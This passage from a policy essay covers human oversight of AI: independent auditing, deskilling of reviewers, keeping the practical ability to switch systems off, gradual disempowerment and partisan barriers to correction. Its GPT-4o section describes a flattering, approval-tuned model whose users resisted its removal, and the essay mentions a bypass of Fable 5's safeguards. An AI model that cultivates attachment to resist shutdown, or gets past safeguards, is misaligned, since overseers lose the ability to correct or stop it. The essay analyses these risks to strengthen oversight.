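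Random assignment and pooled payment have the best evidence, but that evidence is for the Gujarat package as a whole. According to Duflo and colleagues, the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, auditors could collect the higher fee and still invent their readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat measurements.

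Some evidence also supports separating roles. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit rating agency in which the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business. An AI developer can apply this by having whoever can block a launch report to someone other than the head of the product.

Cooling-off rules usually cover too short a time or too few people. The California bill barred auditors from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit, but an auditor could presumably start negotiating the day after the audit ended. A ban that lasted another year or two would be stronger, but it would discourage some good candidates from becoming auditors or regulators, especially if the state did not pay them during the ban.

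Disclosing conflicts of interest is easy, but it is weak on its own and can even backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure is most useful when somebody else can act on it, for example by replacing the auditor. Voters can act on disclosures of political donations, but they may learn the donor's name only after the election.

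### Experts with ties to the industry

The most serious objection to strict independence is that the people best able to judge advanced AI mostly work for the companies that build it or learned their skills there. A regulator that excluded them all might get auditors who are independent but easy to fool. Illinois requires its auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models, so auditors have to hire from the same small group of people.

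This is a good argument against banning everyone who has ever worked for an AI company, but not against changing who chooses and pays auditors. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly once the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them. A former OpenAI researcher could audit another developer, provided she has sold her OpenAI shares, which might gain value if a rival got into trouble. She should not audit OpenAI itself for a few years after leaving.

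Many audit questions do not need an AI specialist. An accountant or a security engineer can find out whether a developer reported an incident within 72 hours, whether its logs are complete, or whether a manager overruled the safety team. The specialists can then concentrate on questions such as whether a test would reveal a dangerous ability.

Changing how auditors are paid does not correct assumptions they share. If most auditors learned to trust the same kind of test at the same few companies, they may all overlook its weakness in good faith. An audit team can guard against this by including someone from another field, such as aviation safety or medicine, and requiring the specialists to answer that person's questions in writing. Governments can also train and employ their own experts, as the UK has done at AISI, but they still need the companies' permission to examine unreleased models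 unless the law gives them a right of access.

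## Keeping the skills needed to judge AI work

An honest officer with accurate records can still approve an AI system's wrong refusal of a claim if she no longer knows how to decide claims herself. Oversight tends to erode the expertise it relies on, because the AI system takes over the work that taught people to recognise mistakes. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation, and researchers have now measured parts of it in people who work with AI.

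An agency that uses AI to recommend decisions on claims can lose expertise in three ways. First, an officer who decided claims by hand for twenty years loses her skill through lack of practice once she only reviews the system's recommendations. This is called deskilling. Second, an officer who joined after the system arrived never learned to decide claims herself. Third, the agency may stop replacing experienced officers who retire, because the work seems to get done without them. An expert can probably recover her skill with some practice, but a beginner may need years of training, and an agency without experts has nobody to train her.

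### Doctors with and without AI

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on or off. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience.

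In the three months before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would have found them before.

The groups may not have been alike, however. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many colonoscopies as before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they looked. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that statistical adjustment probably did not remove all the differences between the patients. Even with the AI on, doctors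 found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that something besides lost skill changed.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. If so, the problem was mainly attention, and it might reverse quickly.

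A newer Norwegian trial fits that explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
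|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. But the less experienced doctors had about a year and a half more practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. For the experienced doctors, a lasting fall of about five percentage points is within the margin of error.

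The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after the AI is gone. That is only partly reassuring for a benefits agency, because if its system fails one morning, its officers, like the Polish doctors, will be working without AI soon after using it.

### Beginners who learn with AI

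In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. A random half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test, about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%), and was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Programmers without AI had typically run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned by fixing these errors.

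How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The four participants who had it write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the ones who chose to ask about concepts.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and no participant's job depended on knowing Trio. More than half had been programming for at least seven years and were beginners only with this library. The result is good evidence that AI can reduce what people learn from a task, but it doesn't show what happens to a trainee over several years. Both researchers have ties to Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain this unwelcome result.

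Other trials point in both directions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews them, and these are some of the clearest results:

| Learners | Help from AI | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 school students learning mathematics | Ordinary chatbot | 17% lower exam scores than students without AI |
| Students in the same trial | Chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable loss |
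| 120 people studying a topic | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| 211 people in a supervised trial | Assistant they could use freely | 0.27 standard deviations higher, mostly still there a week later |
| 968 people practising empathic communication | Comments on their own attempts | 0.98 standard deviations better |

People sometimes learn more with AI than without it. They tend to do better when they attempt the work themselves and the AI explains or comments. But making learners work everything out alone isn't always better. In another trial that Fan describes, students who received only questions to reflect on revised their work less often than students who were told what to fix.

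In the mathematics trial, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but then did worse in the exam. A manager who saw only the practice results would have concluded that they were learning faster. Fan argues that the data AI companies collect have the same weakness, because they record what people produce with AI but not what they can do without it. A benefits agency's count of closed files also fails to show what its staff can do without AI.

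### Organisations that stop hiring beginners

AI often first takes over the simple cases that beginners used to learn on. An agency may then see little reason to employ beginners. Fan cites early evidence that companies adopting AI hire fewer junior staff.

That evidence doesn't show that any organisation has run out of experts, and a shortage would take years to appear. Each employer also has a reason to let others do the training, since a trained officer can leave for a better-paid job. If they all do, there will eventually be no experienced officers to hire.

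### What happened to pilots

Aviation has the longest record of experts supervising a machine that does their job. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration told airlines that it had found an increase in manual handling errors in flight data, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often.

Lack of practice seems to weaken skills. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. The study compared existing groups, so other differences between the pilots may have contributed.

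In a 2014 study of which skills pilots lose, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan their instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

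The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows how serious such a failure can be. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and never recognised it, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Confusing alarms also contributed, so lost skill alone does not explain the crash.

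### Doing a task and judging the result

A manager could accept all this and reply that officers no longer need to decide claims, only to judge the system's decisions, as a food critic judges a meal without cooking it.

People can learn to judge things they don't make. Airport screeners recognise bombs in X-ray images without having built one. They see thousands of images and learn at once whether an inserted threat was there. But a benefits officer who approves a wrong refusal may never hear about it, so reviewing alone teaches her much less.

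Judging is also easier when the mistake is visible. An officer who has never decided a claim can compare the income on the screen with the payslip beside it. She is less likely to realise that a second payslip should exist, because people learn what a complete file looks like by putting one together. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly suggests that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may lose the ability to sense a strategic omission. It is an opinion piece, but the experiments give it some support. Shen and Tamkin's participants lost most on finding errors, and Casner's pilots were better at handling the controls than at recognising a failed instrument.

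Reviewers can therefore probably still judge work they have lost the skill to do if they have independent evidence to compare with the result and regularly learn whether they were right. They are much less likely to keep this ability when they have to notice what is missing or deal with an unfamiliar failure. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies followed reviewers for years after they had stopped doing the work.

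### When a review team runs out of experts

Suppose a benefits agency has 20 officers who can decide a claim unaided and needs at least 12 of them to check the system properly. A fifth of them leave each year. The number left a year later is:

experts next year = 0.8 × experts this year + newly trained experts

| Newly trained experts per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | First year below 12 | Level in the long run |
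|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 8.2 | Year 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 17.0 | 14.6 | 12.7 | 11.1 | Year 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 15.1 | 14.1 | Year 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 17.0 | Never | 15 |

In the long run, the number of experts equals the number of new experts per year divided by 0.2, so the agency has to train an average of 2.4 a year to keep 12.

Because training takes time, a shortage of experts is hard to fix once it appears. Suppose training takes three years, and the agency has been training one expert a year. In year 4 it notices the shortage and starts taking on four trainees a year. The first four qualify in year 7. By then the team has shrunk to about nine, and it doesn't get back above 12 until year 8. To avoid the shortage, the agency would have had to expand its training in year 1, when its 17 experts seemed to be five more than it needed.

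The table also assumes that everyone who stays keeps their skill. If a quarter of the officers could no longer decide a claim unaided, the agency that trains one new expert a year would fall below 12 in year 2 instead of year 4. But a better AI system might need fewer people to check it. If eight were enough, the same agency would not fall short until year 8.

### Skills that nobody misses

People have lost many skills to machines without regretting it. Few engineers can use a slide rule, but this hasn't made their bridges worse. Flying became much safer as automation spread, even if some pilots now fly less well by hand. A patient cares whether the doctor and the AI together find the adenoma, not whether the doctor could have found it alone.

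This is a good argument against preserving every skill that a machine takes over, but it is weaker where people need the skill to notice that the machine is wrong. An engineer who doubts one calculator can use another, but a benefits agency may have no independent way to check its system except people who understand claims. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the subject back about a decade later, partly out of a similar concern about having no alternative if an attack disabled the satellites for every ship at once.

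### What the remedies cost

There is little direct evidence on how to prevent deskilling from AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that no established solution exists yet. An agency can at least work out what each remedy would cost.

Suppose an officer works 20 days a month and can review 60 claims a day with the system or decide 20 without it. If she decides a claim before seeing the system's answer, she needs another two minutes to compare that answer with her own. The figures for junior posts assume a team of 12 experts and seven trainees, where each trainee takes up a tenth of an expert's time.

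| Remedy | Loss of output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One day a month without AI | 3.3% | Officers' own mistakes affect real claimants |
| Deciding 20 claims a month before seeing the AI's answer | 3.8% | Officers may look at the answer first |
| One day a quarter in a simulator | 1.7% | Someone has to build realistic cases |
| Protected junior posts | About 6% of the experts' time, plus salaries, less whatever the trainees produce | Trained people may leave |
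| One day of tests a year | 0.4% | Tests reveal lost skill but don't restore it |

**Scheduled work without AI** resembles the real task most closely, but its main drawback may be missed diagnoses rather than lost output. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about eight percentage points. If that holds, doctors who practise without AI on 100 patients would detect adenomas in about eight fewer of them. Doctors would do better to practise on recorded examinations.

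**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer** takes slightly longer than handling the same number of claims on a day without AI, but the claimant benefits from both judgements. It can also help counter automation bias, so an agency may want it anyway.

**Simulators** suit failures that are too rare or too dangerous to practise on real cases. Airlines use them for engine fires, and a benefits agency could replay old claims with planted errors or without the system's recommendations. Simulators are less useful for beginners, who also need practice dealing with claimants and employers.

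**Protected junior posts** are the only remedy here that replaces people who leave. Trainees could still use AI, preferably a version that comments on their decisions instead of making them. Such a version may take very little work to set up, since researchers in the mathematics trial produced the harmless version of the chatbot by changing its instructions.

**Periodic tests** are cheap enough to run first, and they show whether an agency needs the more expensive remedies. The tests have to be supervised, because in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

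Each officer should decide some old claims unaided and review some recommendations that contain planted errors. If officers have become worse at deciding claims but still catch the errors, including missing documents, the agency may not need to preserve their ability to decide claims unaided, unless it needs those officers to keep payments going when the system is off.

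## Keeping the ability to switch a system off

Suppose an update makes the benefits system refuse claims it should pay. The agency's director knows about the fault and has the legal right to switch the system off, and the stop button works. But if she presses it, thousands of people will wait weeks for their money, so she leaves the system running while the supplier looks for a fix. This is called dependence: stopping or replacing a system would be so disruptive or expensive that the people with the right to do it don't.

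The agency can lose the ability to switch the system off while keeping the right to do so. It might let experienced officers go, then scrap its paper forms, then connect its payment software directly to the AI system. Each step saves money, and nobody ever decides to make the agency permanently dependent on AI.

### When stopping costs too much

People stop a system when the harm they expect from running it exceeds the cost of interrupting it. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance each day of causing a €100 million loss, an expected loss of €1 million a day. If interrupting the system costs €2 million a day, stopping it is not worthwhile. A fallback, a tested way to continue the work while the system is off, might cut that cost to €0.6 million a day, which would make stopping worthwhile even though the fault is just as dangerous.

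Dividing the cost of a day's interruption by the size of the loss gives the highest daily risk that the organisation will tolerate:

| | Cost of interruption per day | Highest daily risk tolerated | Chance of the loss within 30 days at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | €2 million | 2% | 45% |
| Fallback | €0.6 million | 0.6% | 17% |

A fallback also helps when somebody else stops the system. If the supplier cuts the organisation off for ten days, the interruption costs €6 million with the fallback and €20 million without it.

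This simplified rule leaves out who suffers the harm. If half of the €100 million would fall on outsiders and the organisation ignores that half, its own expected loss is only €0.5 million a day, and it will keep the system running even with the fallback. A regulator then has to order the stop or make the organisation pay for the harm. The cost of interruption is also more certain than the expected loss. It starts today and appears in the accounts, while the 1% is an estimate that a manager under pressure can argue down.

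Stopping a system is least disruptive before anyone relies on it, which is one reason an AI laboratory can pause a training run more easily than a product.

### Outages, withdrawals and the Pentagon

Operational dependence means that work stops when the system does. On the afternoon of 3 September 2026, several of the best-known AI services had trouble. According to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), Anthropic's Claude slowed down badly at 15:23 local time, and the company installed a fix at 18:16. ChatGPT was slow and unstable from 16:43 to 18:55. A company that kept ChatGPT as its backup for Claude would have had neither working properly for 93 minutes. The providers identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Most organisations can survive an afternoon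 like this.

Withdrawals can last longer. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models released three days earlier, after learning of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all its customers. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

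The damage was probably small. Anthropic's other models kept working, and IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) pointed out that hardly any European company could have built its business on models that new. The same order against a model that customers had used for two years would have done far more damage, with just as little warning.

In these cases somebody else interrupted the service, but the US Department of Defense decided for itself to stop using an AI system, and took more than seven months to do so. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped, more than five weeks after the deadline, according to a BBC report published by MyJoyOnline,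 *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

Part of the difficulty was technical. Maven, the department's main platform for intelligence data, relied on prompts and automated workflows that people had built with Anthropic's tools. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a contractor's estimate that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff also delayed on purpose because they preferred Claude to the alternatives, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the dispute would end first. Some people fell back on searching data by hand in Excel.

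Official progress reports were unreliable. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven and said the department was still using it in operations against Iran a week before the October announcement. An overseer who orders a system stopped should therefore check usage logs as well as asking whether the system has stopped.

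The 220 days do not show how fast the department could stop using Anthropic's AI in an emergency, because it had a six-month deadline, was fighting a war, and was not responding to a dangerous fault. Whether the order was justified is a separate question. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that courts sided with Anthropic in one related case and with the government in another.

### What banks have to plan for

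European banks have to prepare for the loss of a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. This would normally include an AI model that a bank rents over the internet. The strategy has to cover disruption, declining quality and early termination of the contract, according to a summary by the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM. Banks must also test their exit plans. They must test their continuity plans, which cover shorter disruptions, at least once a year.

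DORA also lists circumstances in which a bank must be able to end a contract. One is when the arrangement prevents the authorities from supervising the bank effectively, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. A benefits agency could copy this clause so that it could end its contract with a supplier that refused to show auditors its records.

DORA sets no universal deadline for completing an exit. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* describes the practical test as whether a bank can leave a supplier without an outage longer than the affected function can tolerate. If a bank can go only four hours without fraud checks but needs three months to move them to a new supplier, it needs another way to check for fraud in the meantime, even if its contract allows an exit. The article warns that legal teams often finish their part early and leave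 operations staff with an impossible timetable.

A bank with a plan for changing suppliers may still be unable to stop using AI. If the bank discovers that every available model misjudges the same kind of transaction, changing suppliers won't help, and it will need people or simpler software that can do the work without AI.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users can also depend on a system emotionally, and may then oppose its removal even if the company that runs it is ready to switch it off. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o to correct a fault. In August it removed the model from ChatGPT because it was replacing it with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI gave in within 24 hours and restored the model for paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026).

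Many of the complaints were about more than affection. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. In 402 of them (27%), users expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and in 93 (6%) they expressed both attachment and dependence on it for work. Other users objected that OpenAI had removed, without notice, a tool they paid for, which is a reasonable complaint about any product. The sample consists of protest posts, so it doesn't show how common attachment is among ChatGPT users in general.

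The loss was clearly painful for some people. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments from the days of the switch, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and described the old model as "like a friend of my heart".

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This can happen without the model intending it, because training on users' approval favours models that users like, and people defend what they like. Public pressure against switching a model off could therefore be greatest for the models that flatter people most, including harmful ones. By late 2025, families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides.

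OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and, unlike the previous time, did not reverse the decision. OpenAI (2026) had given two weeks' notice and explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how many people cared, because only paying customers had got the model back after its first removal. The share among people who could choose it must therefore have been higher, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

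Since August, users had had six months to move, most had done so, and OpenAI had added warmer conversational styles to its newer models. Nobody has tested which of these changes mattered most. Together they look like a sensible way to retire a popular model, but six months is too long if the model is dangerous. A company that offers an AI companion could prepare to shut it down suddenly by telling users from the start that the model may disappear, letting them export their conversations, and having a safer replacement ready.

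### Institutions that no longer need people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. Governments and companies respond to people's wishes partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over most of what people do, institutions lose this reason to respond to them, even if elections and laws stay the same. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. They believe this could end in an existential catastrophe, with people unable to recover control.

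Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, so a general strike threatens most of its income. If that share later falls to 10% and AI companies pay most of the rest, the same strike threatens only a tenth of its income, while switching off the AI systems threatens far more. The government then has less financial reason to listen to the public and more to keep the AI systems running.

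Changes in one institution can also speed up changes in others. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend money to change the law, and a country that keeps people in jobs to preserve their influence may fall behind one that doesn't. Because of this competition, people could lose influence even if no leader wanted that.

The argument is conceptual, and nobody has observed the whole process. Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, because they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much, but even this simpler version of the claim is disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian.

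*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such scenarios assume AI advances without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is open to doubt because people who lose their jobs can still vote, protest and stop buying things, and they might force a government to slow AI down while they still have that influence.

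Another reason for doubt is that most pensioners do no paid work, yet governments in democracies are very attentive to them because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' rights depend on courts, police forces and civil services that people still run. A more hopeful reply is that people could use their own AI systems to notice the decline and organise against it, provided those systems really served them.

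These objections make gradual disempowerment an uncertain forecast, but there is still reason to prepare early, because a society that waits for proof may have to act when stopping is hardest and the public has the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues also call for better data. A government could start by recording which of its essential services can still run without AI, and for how long.

### Preparing to stop

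An organisation can keep its right to stop a system usable by doing five things before it needs them:

1. List the critical uses of the system.
2. Set the longest tolerable outage for each one.
3. Keep a fallback that can last that long, and rehearse it.
4. Limit reliance on any one supplier.
5. Name the people who may stop the system, and protect them from penalties for doing so.

The list should include AI inside other companies' software. After the Pentagon decided to remove Anthropic's products, it had to order its contractors to find out how much they relied on the company. Not everything on the list needs a fallback. An agency can do without an experimental chatbot for a month, and an analyst quoted in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* thinks AI still mostly speeds up applications rather than forming a core part of them. For critical uses, the list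 should also include the prompts, settings and accounts staff would need to restart the system or move to another one.

To decide how long an outage it can tolerate, the agency has to know what happens to the people who wait. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive each day. Of these, 100 are urgent and need a decision the same day, and the rest can wait up to ten working days. The agency's 20 officers can each review 60 claims a day with the system or decide 20 without it. During an outage, they take urgent claims first and then the oldest. The table also shows what happens if eight of the officers have lost the skill to decide claims without the system.

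| Fallback | Claims decided per day with the system off | Longest outage within the limits | Time to clear the backlog from a five-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | less than 1 working day | 25 working days |
| 12 officers decide by hand | 240 | about 12 working days | 19 working days |
| 20 officers decide by hand | 400 | 15 working days | 15 working days |

The director can hardly stop the system without a fallback. With 12 skilled officers, the agency could just about get through an outage of 12 working days, the length of the Fable 5 withdrawal. The fallback can be slower than the AI system and still be useful, because even 240 decisions a day cover every urgent claim.

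A rehearsal should switch the real system off. The agency could begin with an hour and work up to a full day. On these figures, a full day's stop would leave 600 claims to clear over the next three days. The agency should measure how long the stop takes to work, whether urgent payments go out, and how many errors the officers make. If officers working by hand make more serious errors than the faulty system would, stopping the system makes things worse, and the agency has to improve the fallback first. A drill in a quiet week will make the fallback look better than it would be in a busy one.

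A second supplier protects the agency if the first one goes bankrupt, raises its prices or loses a model. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. But two suppliers can be down at the same time, as the outages of 3 September showed, and both may be subject to the same government. After the June withdrawal, some European researchers called for Europe to build its own models, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that it should secure access to American ones through contracts and credible trade threats (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Many companies still choose American suppliers because their products work better, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Whichever course Europe takes, a benefits agency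 can keep enough skilled officers to continue operating.

People authorized to stop the system need protection because most justified stops will look needless afterwards. If the daily chance of disaster is 1%, 99 out of 100 one-day stops prevent nothing. A manager who judges each stop by its result would punish almost every correct decision. The agency should commit in writing, before anyone has to make such a decision, to judging it by what the person knew at the time.

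Pilots face a similar choice when an approach becomes unstable, for example because the plane is too fast or too high. Airline rules generally required crews to break off such approaches, but in 2017 the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, reported that they did so only about 3% of the time. Most of the landings that crews continued ended safely, which probably made later crews less willing to break off. Many airlines now promise not to punish pilots for abandoning a landing, but the low rate suggests that permission is not enough and that people also need to practise stopping.

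At any hour, at least two people should have the authority to stop the system, in case one is absent or has been threatened. Letting one person stop the system but requiring two to agree before it restarts also makes sense, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a premature restart.

### Drills that never happen

Repeatedly postponing drills is the clearest sign that an organisation is losing the ability to stop using its AI system. There may be a good reason to postpone once, such as a flu outbreak among the officers. But if the agency is always too busy to work without AI for one planned day, it couldn't cope with an unexpected outage that lasted a week.

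Drills can also fail to test anything important. The agency might switch off the letter-drafting tool every quarter and never touch the system that decides claims. Its fallback plan might name officers who retired two years ago. Managers might keep raising the error rate at which they say they would stop using the system, from 2% of claims one year to 5% the next, without new evidence that the errors do less harm.

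There seems to be little research on which of these signs best predicts that a stop will fail, so the agency needs a simple rule that managers can't easily reinterpret. For example, the director could approve one postponement, but a second would count as a failed drill. She would then have to tell the board that the agency can't currently switch the system off, and the agency could not give the system any new work until a drill succeeded.

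## Correcting AI in a politically divided society

Political division can block a correction even when everyone in an agency does their job well. Suppose the benefits agency has skilled officers, a rehearsed fallback and a director willing to stop the system. The governing party introduced the system and campaigned on it, and auditors now find that it wrongly refuses 3% of claims. If the minister approves a stop, the opposition will call the whole reform a failure, so she attacks the audit instead.

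### Where a correction can stall

People can disagree about policy, for example about how many wrong refusals are acceptable if the system also stops fraud. They can disagree about facts, such as whether the 3% is right. They can also simply dislike the other camp, which political scientists call affective polarisation. These divisions block different steps:

| Step | Main obstacle | At the benefits office |
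|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | Disagreement about facts | Supporters of the reform dismiss the audit because an opposition-run city paid for it |
| Agreeing that it is a problem | Disagreement about policy | Both parties accept the 3%, but one thinks it a fair price for stopping fraud |
| Acting | Disagreement about policy, or hostility | Both parties want a fix, but the opposition votes it down to deny the minister a success |
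| Accepting the action | Hostility | Offices run by the other party keep using the system, and the next government restores it |

A second audit might settle a dispute about the 3%, but it won't help if both parties accept the figure and disagree about how much it matters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Democratic and Republican officials agreed more about AI's effects than about how to regulate it.

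### What voters in each party want

Among American voters, the party gap on AI depends on the question. YouGov (2026) and Fox News (2026) found the parties close together on the speed of AI development and on protecting the public. A University of Maryland survey found slightly more support for government audits among Republicans, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). The parties were further apart on whether the government has regulated AI enough, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and on American leadership, according to a Pew Research Center survey (2026).

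| Statement | Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% |
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% |
| Government should be able to audit AI already in use | University of Maryland, August 2025 | 78% | 82% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
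| It is extremely or very important that the US leads in AI | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 34% | 54% |
| The US should coordinate AI rules with other countries | Fox News, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% |

So majorities in both parties want more regulation, although the Democratic majority is much larger. Each of the two statements about America's position in the world has majority support in only one party. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

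Annenberg surveyed largely the same people twice in 2026, so it is the best guide to change during the year. Between the first survey (February–March) and the second (June–July), the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, though changes this small could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby grew much more, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Democrats' and Republicans' views of the companies have diverged over a longer period. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026).

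Trust in the government to regulate AI changed most. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Democrats were the less confident party, with 74% lacking confidence compared with 61% of Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The main reason is probably that the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. A president who orders a company to withdraw a model therefore can't count on support from everyone who wants stricter rules.

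It is less clear how much voters care. After the November 2026 elections, a Republican polling firm found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Both can be right, since an issue can matter to many people without being their most important one.

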